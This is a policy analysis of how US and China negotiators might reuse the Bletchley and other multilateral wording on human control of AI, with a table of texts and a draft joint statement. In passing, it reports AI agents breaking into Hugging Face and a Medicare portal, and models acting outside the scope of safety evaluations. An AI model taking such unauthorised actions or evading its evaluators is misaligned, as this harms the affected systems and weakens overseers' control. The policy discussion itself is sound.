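The next session of the dialogue was due in November. China had been noncommittal about it for weeks. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026). On 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, EconoTimes still described the session as forthcoming.

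No public account of a session seems to have appeared by early December. The session may have been postponed, or it may have taken place quietly, as part of the leaders' meeting or among officials in Shenzhen. Xinhua had reported the September exchange in New York in a single sentence, so a later session could also have received little coverage.

A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that China has set out no clear public agenda for the talks and has left the United States to propose most of the items. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason the two governments need to keep talking. If the commentary is right about the agenda, control risk will be discussed mainly if American officials raise it. The most closely related item they have described is Bessent's exchange of practices for testing models before release. Those tests could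 include whether a model evades its overseers, but they could just as easily be limited to whether it helps people write malware.

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expects them to discuss the tariff cuts and the trade truce left unsettled in Shenzhen.

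## Whether the existing wording can serve as precedent

If Trump and Xi wanted to mention control risk in Miami, their officials could draw on 17 sets of multilateral wording. The last column of the table lists only public objections, so it leaves out policies that merely fit badly with a text.

| Text | Forum | US | China | Phrase on human control or oversight | Grade | Disowned since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
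| AI Principles, June 2019 | G20 | Consensus | Consensus | Safeguards that leave room for people to decide | 3 | No |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, November 2019 | CCW | Consensus | Consensus | Human responsibility "must be retained" | 3 | No |
| Call to action, February 2023 | REAIM | Endorsed | Endorsed | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | 3 | No |
| New Delhi Leaders' Declaration, September 2023 | G20 | Consensus | Consensus | Human oversight, in a list | 3 | No |
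| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI summits | Endorsed | Endorsed | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 4 | No |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | General Assembly | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsored | Human oversight, for example "through review of automated decisions" | 3 | US rejects the development goals in it |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | General Assembly | Co-sponsored | Lead sponsor | None | 2 | No |
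| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | General Assembly | Consensus | Consensus | "robust human oversight of AI systems" | 3 | US rejects references to its parent Pact |
| Rio de Janeiro Declaration, November 2024 | G20 | Consensus | Consensus | Human oversight, in a list | 3 | No |
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 | General Assembly | For | Probably for | None in its main request | At least 1 | US opposed a similar text in 2025 |
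| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | General Assembly | Consensus | Consensus | "robust human oversight", as a topic | 3 | US objects to the panel it created |
| Gyeongju Declaration and AI Initiative, November 2025 | APEC | Consensus | Consensus | None | 0 | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | AI summits | Endorsed | Endorsed | None | 0 | No |
| Finance chair's statement, September 2026 | G20 | Consensus | Consensus on the AI passages | None | 2 | No |
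| Innovation statement and Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 | Consensus | Consensus | None | 1 | No |
| Experts' report on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | CCW | Consensus | Consensus | "control and human judgment" | 3 | No |
| Shenzhen Outlook and technology statement, November 2026 | APEC | Consensus | Consensus | None | 2 | No |

Nine entries reach grade 3 and only the Bletchley Declaration reaches grade 4. The American objections concern development goals and the UN's role, not any phrase about human control.

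### A draft in two sentences

The draft below combines the Bletchley phrase with wording the two governments have published about their own meetings. Italics mark everything they have not accepted before, apart from small connecting words.

> The two countries recognise that substantial risks may arise from unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent in today's most advanced models. They affirm the need to maintain human control over *these models*, and will use the bilateral communication channel for AI incidents *to tell each other about harmful actions* emanating from their territory *that a model's developer did not intend*.

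| Words in the draft | Where both governments accepted them | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| "substantial risks may arise from" | Bletchley, 2023 | Leaves out misuse |
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley, 2023 | Nothing |
| "today's most advanced models" | Bletchley, 2023, in the definition of frontier AI | Makes them the subject of the warning |
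| "the need to maintain human control over" | Lima, 2024 | The object was the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Washington, September 2026 | Nothing, but the American version has "SI" |
| "emanating from their territory" | Washington, 2015, on hacking | Applies it to AI |

Leaving out misuse makes the first sentence entirely about control. Either side could easily ask for misuse to be restored, since the Declaration names the two risks separately. "Today's most advanced models" is useful because it contains neither "AI" nor "SI". The second sentence still needs one of those names. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, so "the bilateral communication channel" alone could refer to either channel.

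The first gap comes from the two words after "human control over", which turn a principle about one decision into a principle about a technology. A government can comply with the Lima understanding by making sure that a person decides whether to launch. It is much less clear what a government would have to do to keep control of a model, especially one that thousands of companies run.

China has already filled this gap on its own. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two sides should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). The Chinese government also included the point in its written readout of the talks, though not in the list of agreed outcomes. Bessent's remark in New York about human judgment is close to an American equivalent, but no joint text contains either statement.

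The gap at the end of the draft is harder to fill because no text that both governments joined describes a model doing something nobody intended. The Seoul ministers described this, but without China. "Did not intend" covers the Medicare break-in, whereas "against its developer's instructions" could exclude it, since nothing suggests that anyone had told the agent not to break in.

The clause would bind both sides in practice. American models broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and the German Marshall Fund commentary lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations this year. Each government would therefore have embarrassing incidents to report.

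### Five questions for the draft

Neither government has backed away from any of the phrases. The incident channel is about ten weeks old. The UK government last updated its published copy of the Bletchley text on 13 February 2025, two days after Vance's speech in Paris, and that copy still lists the United States. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) calls the Lima nuclear principle "untouched since" 2024, and nobody has built on it.

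The US and Chinese presidents accepted the Lima wording, and the channel was an outcome of a state visit. For the Bletchley phrase, the two countries were represented only by a commerce secretary and a vice minister. If Trump and Xi published the draft, the phrase would have the backing of both leaders for the first time, which would be a large part of the gain.

The draft is weakest on whether the terms mean the same in English and Chinese. The Bletchley phrase has no official Chinese version, and even "human control" is less settled than it looks. Xinhua's English version assigns control to "the two sides", whereas the Chinese readout quoted by Lonergan has "AI must be kept under human control", without assigning it to anyone. These are probably two translations of one Chinese sentence.

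Lonergan also notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly in terms of regime and party security. An official with that concern might consider a chatbot out of control if it helped a user write forbidden political commentary, while an American official would say that it had done what its user asked. Shared wording could hide that disagreement until somebody first used the channel.

**Do they cover frontier models, in civilian and military use?** The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier models by what they can do and never mentions military use, so it excludes neither civilian nor military models. The UN resolutions on civilian AI exclude military AI, and the Lima wording covers only nuclear weapons. The draft would require each government to report on its own military agents, which neither is likely to do. The two governments would probably add the UN's exclusion for military AI.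 That would make little difference in cases like Medicare and Hugging Face, where the agents belonged to a company.

The United States and China have both used the Lima and Washington wording bilaterally. Neither has used the Bletchley phrase bilaterally, even at Woodside two weeks after accepting it.

The phrase that covers AI departing from human intent therefore does badly on rank, translation and bilateral use, and the phrases that do well on those points don't cover that risk.

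### The case that precedent exists

Matt Clifford thought that having the Declaration in writing could be useful later, and the text allows for this. The governments resolve to support a research network that complements "existing and new multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". A bilateral statement on the same risk would fit that wording, although it refers to research.

Lonergan makes a more recent connection, reading China's September statement on human control as an echo of the Lima understanding. Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI industry. If that is right, weak wording is less of a problem, because telling the other government what worries you can be useful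 even if no one could enforce the wording.

Chinese officials have continued to call for human control of AI. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But he also wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which is close to what Kratsios rejects. American negotiators would need wording that accepts human control without also implying support for global rules.

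Analysts in both countries see some room for this. Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing summit in May with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. The German Marshall Fund commentary expressed low expectations for the September summit, given that past engagement had produced little but frustration. It still suggested that talks could prepare for more serious coordination later.

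### The case against it

The control phrase comes from a single declaration endorsed by ministers, which is the simplest objection to using it as precedent. The second mention of "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration hardly weakens that objection. Leaders can still borrow wording from a lower-ranking text, as Obama and Xi did when they took the verbs for their hacking pledge from a report by UN experts. But those verbs were ordinary legal language, while the Bletchley phrase is the entire substance of its sentence.

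A related objection is that a different American administration accepted the existing wording. This applies less to the grade 3 texts, because Trump was president when the United States joined four of the nine, two in 2019 and two since 2025. Administrations of both parties have therefore accepted human oversight and responsibility. Only the Biden administration, however, accepted the grade 4 phrase. In September Trump wanted the technology left as it was, and Yang writes of the summit that "He got his wish."

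Others would say that the phrase is too vague to commit anyone. Fortune (2023) called the Declaration "a pretty good snapshot" of how governments then understood AI, but describing their understanding does not commit them to act. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who welcomed the Declaration, warned that it was exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. The agents of 2026 largely fit that description, and the phrase does not specify what anyone should do about them.

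The vagueness has limits, though. The UK government's press release shortened the phrase to issues of control "of" frontier AI, so the host evidently meant that people might fail to control the AI itself. An acknowledgment also needs less precision than a promise, because it only admits that something can happen. The objection is still strong enough that the first sentence of the draft would achieve little without the notification clause, which has an observable result, since a government either reports an incident or does not. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) expected future engagement with China to focus on "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks", and Washington could test a commitment to report incidents.

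The change of name from AI to SI is a smaller obstacle. Each government could insert its own term in the draft's one reference to the channel, as both did in the September outcomes. The draft's first sentence does not need the name, which would cause more trouble there.

Yang raises the deeper problem that most AI risk, unlike nuclear weapons, is not confined to a few states, known places and chains of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February to a majority in September. If an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers and the model breaks into a hospital's systems, it is hard to say which government should have been maintaining control. The Lima phrase carries over the assumption that the two governments possess what they are discussing.

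This is a good reason not to treat the second sentence as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to drop the notification clause, because "emanating from their territory" would at least make the government where the model was running responsible for giving the warning. It is less certain that this government could explain what had happened. Yang describes the channel, for now, as an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng with no standing technical staff.

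### Old words or new ones

Reusing the existing wording would save time and give officials some protection from criticism, but it would add little information. Both governments accepted in 2023 that issues of control might arise, and AI agents have since broken into real systems. Repeating that such issues "may arise" could seem timid, or even evasive, to anyone who has followed the news.

New wording could describe those events plainly, for example by saying that AI agents have taken harmful actions that nobody told them to take. But each new phrase needs clearance in both capitals, and a reluctant official can delay it indefinitely.

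A third possibility is wording that each government already uses and that appears in some shared text. "Hard to predict" is in both the Bletchley Declaration and Trump's AI Action Plan. "Control and human judgment", from the September report on autonomous weapons, combines Beijing's preferred term with Washington's, and neither government blocked it this year. A new sentence could use both phrases by saying that the most advanced models are hard to predict and that people must therefore keep control and judgment over them. This administration would probably accept that more readily than anything explicitly tied to Bletchley. But the sentence would be grade 3, because a model can be unpredictable without acting against anyone's intent.

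Negotiators would probably use their limited time best by taking the statement of risk from existing wording and bargaining over the notification clause. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Routine notices about small incidents would help form that habit and gradually give both sides a shared record of what "issues of control" look like.

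Proposing the Bletchley phrase also risks an American rejection. The phrase has remained usable partly because nobody has asked the Trump administration about it. If an American official refused it in writing, or the White House publicly called it a relic of Biden's policy, the next negotiator could no longer present it as language both governments accept. It would be safer to raise the phrase informally with the officials who would have to clear it, and only then put it in a draft.
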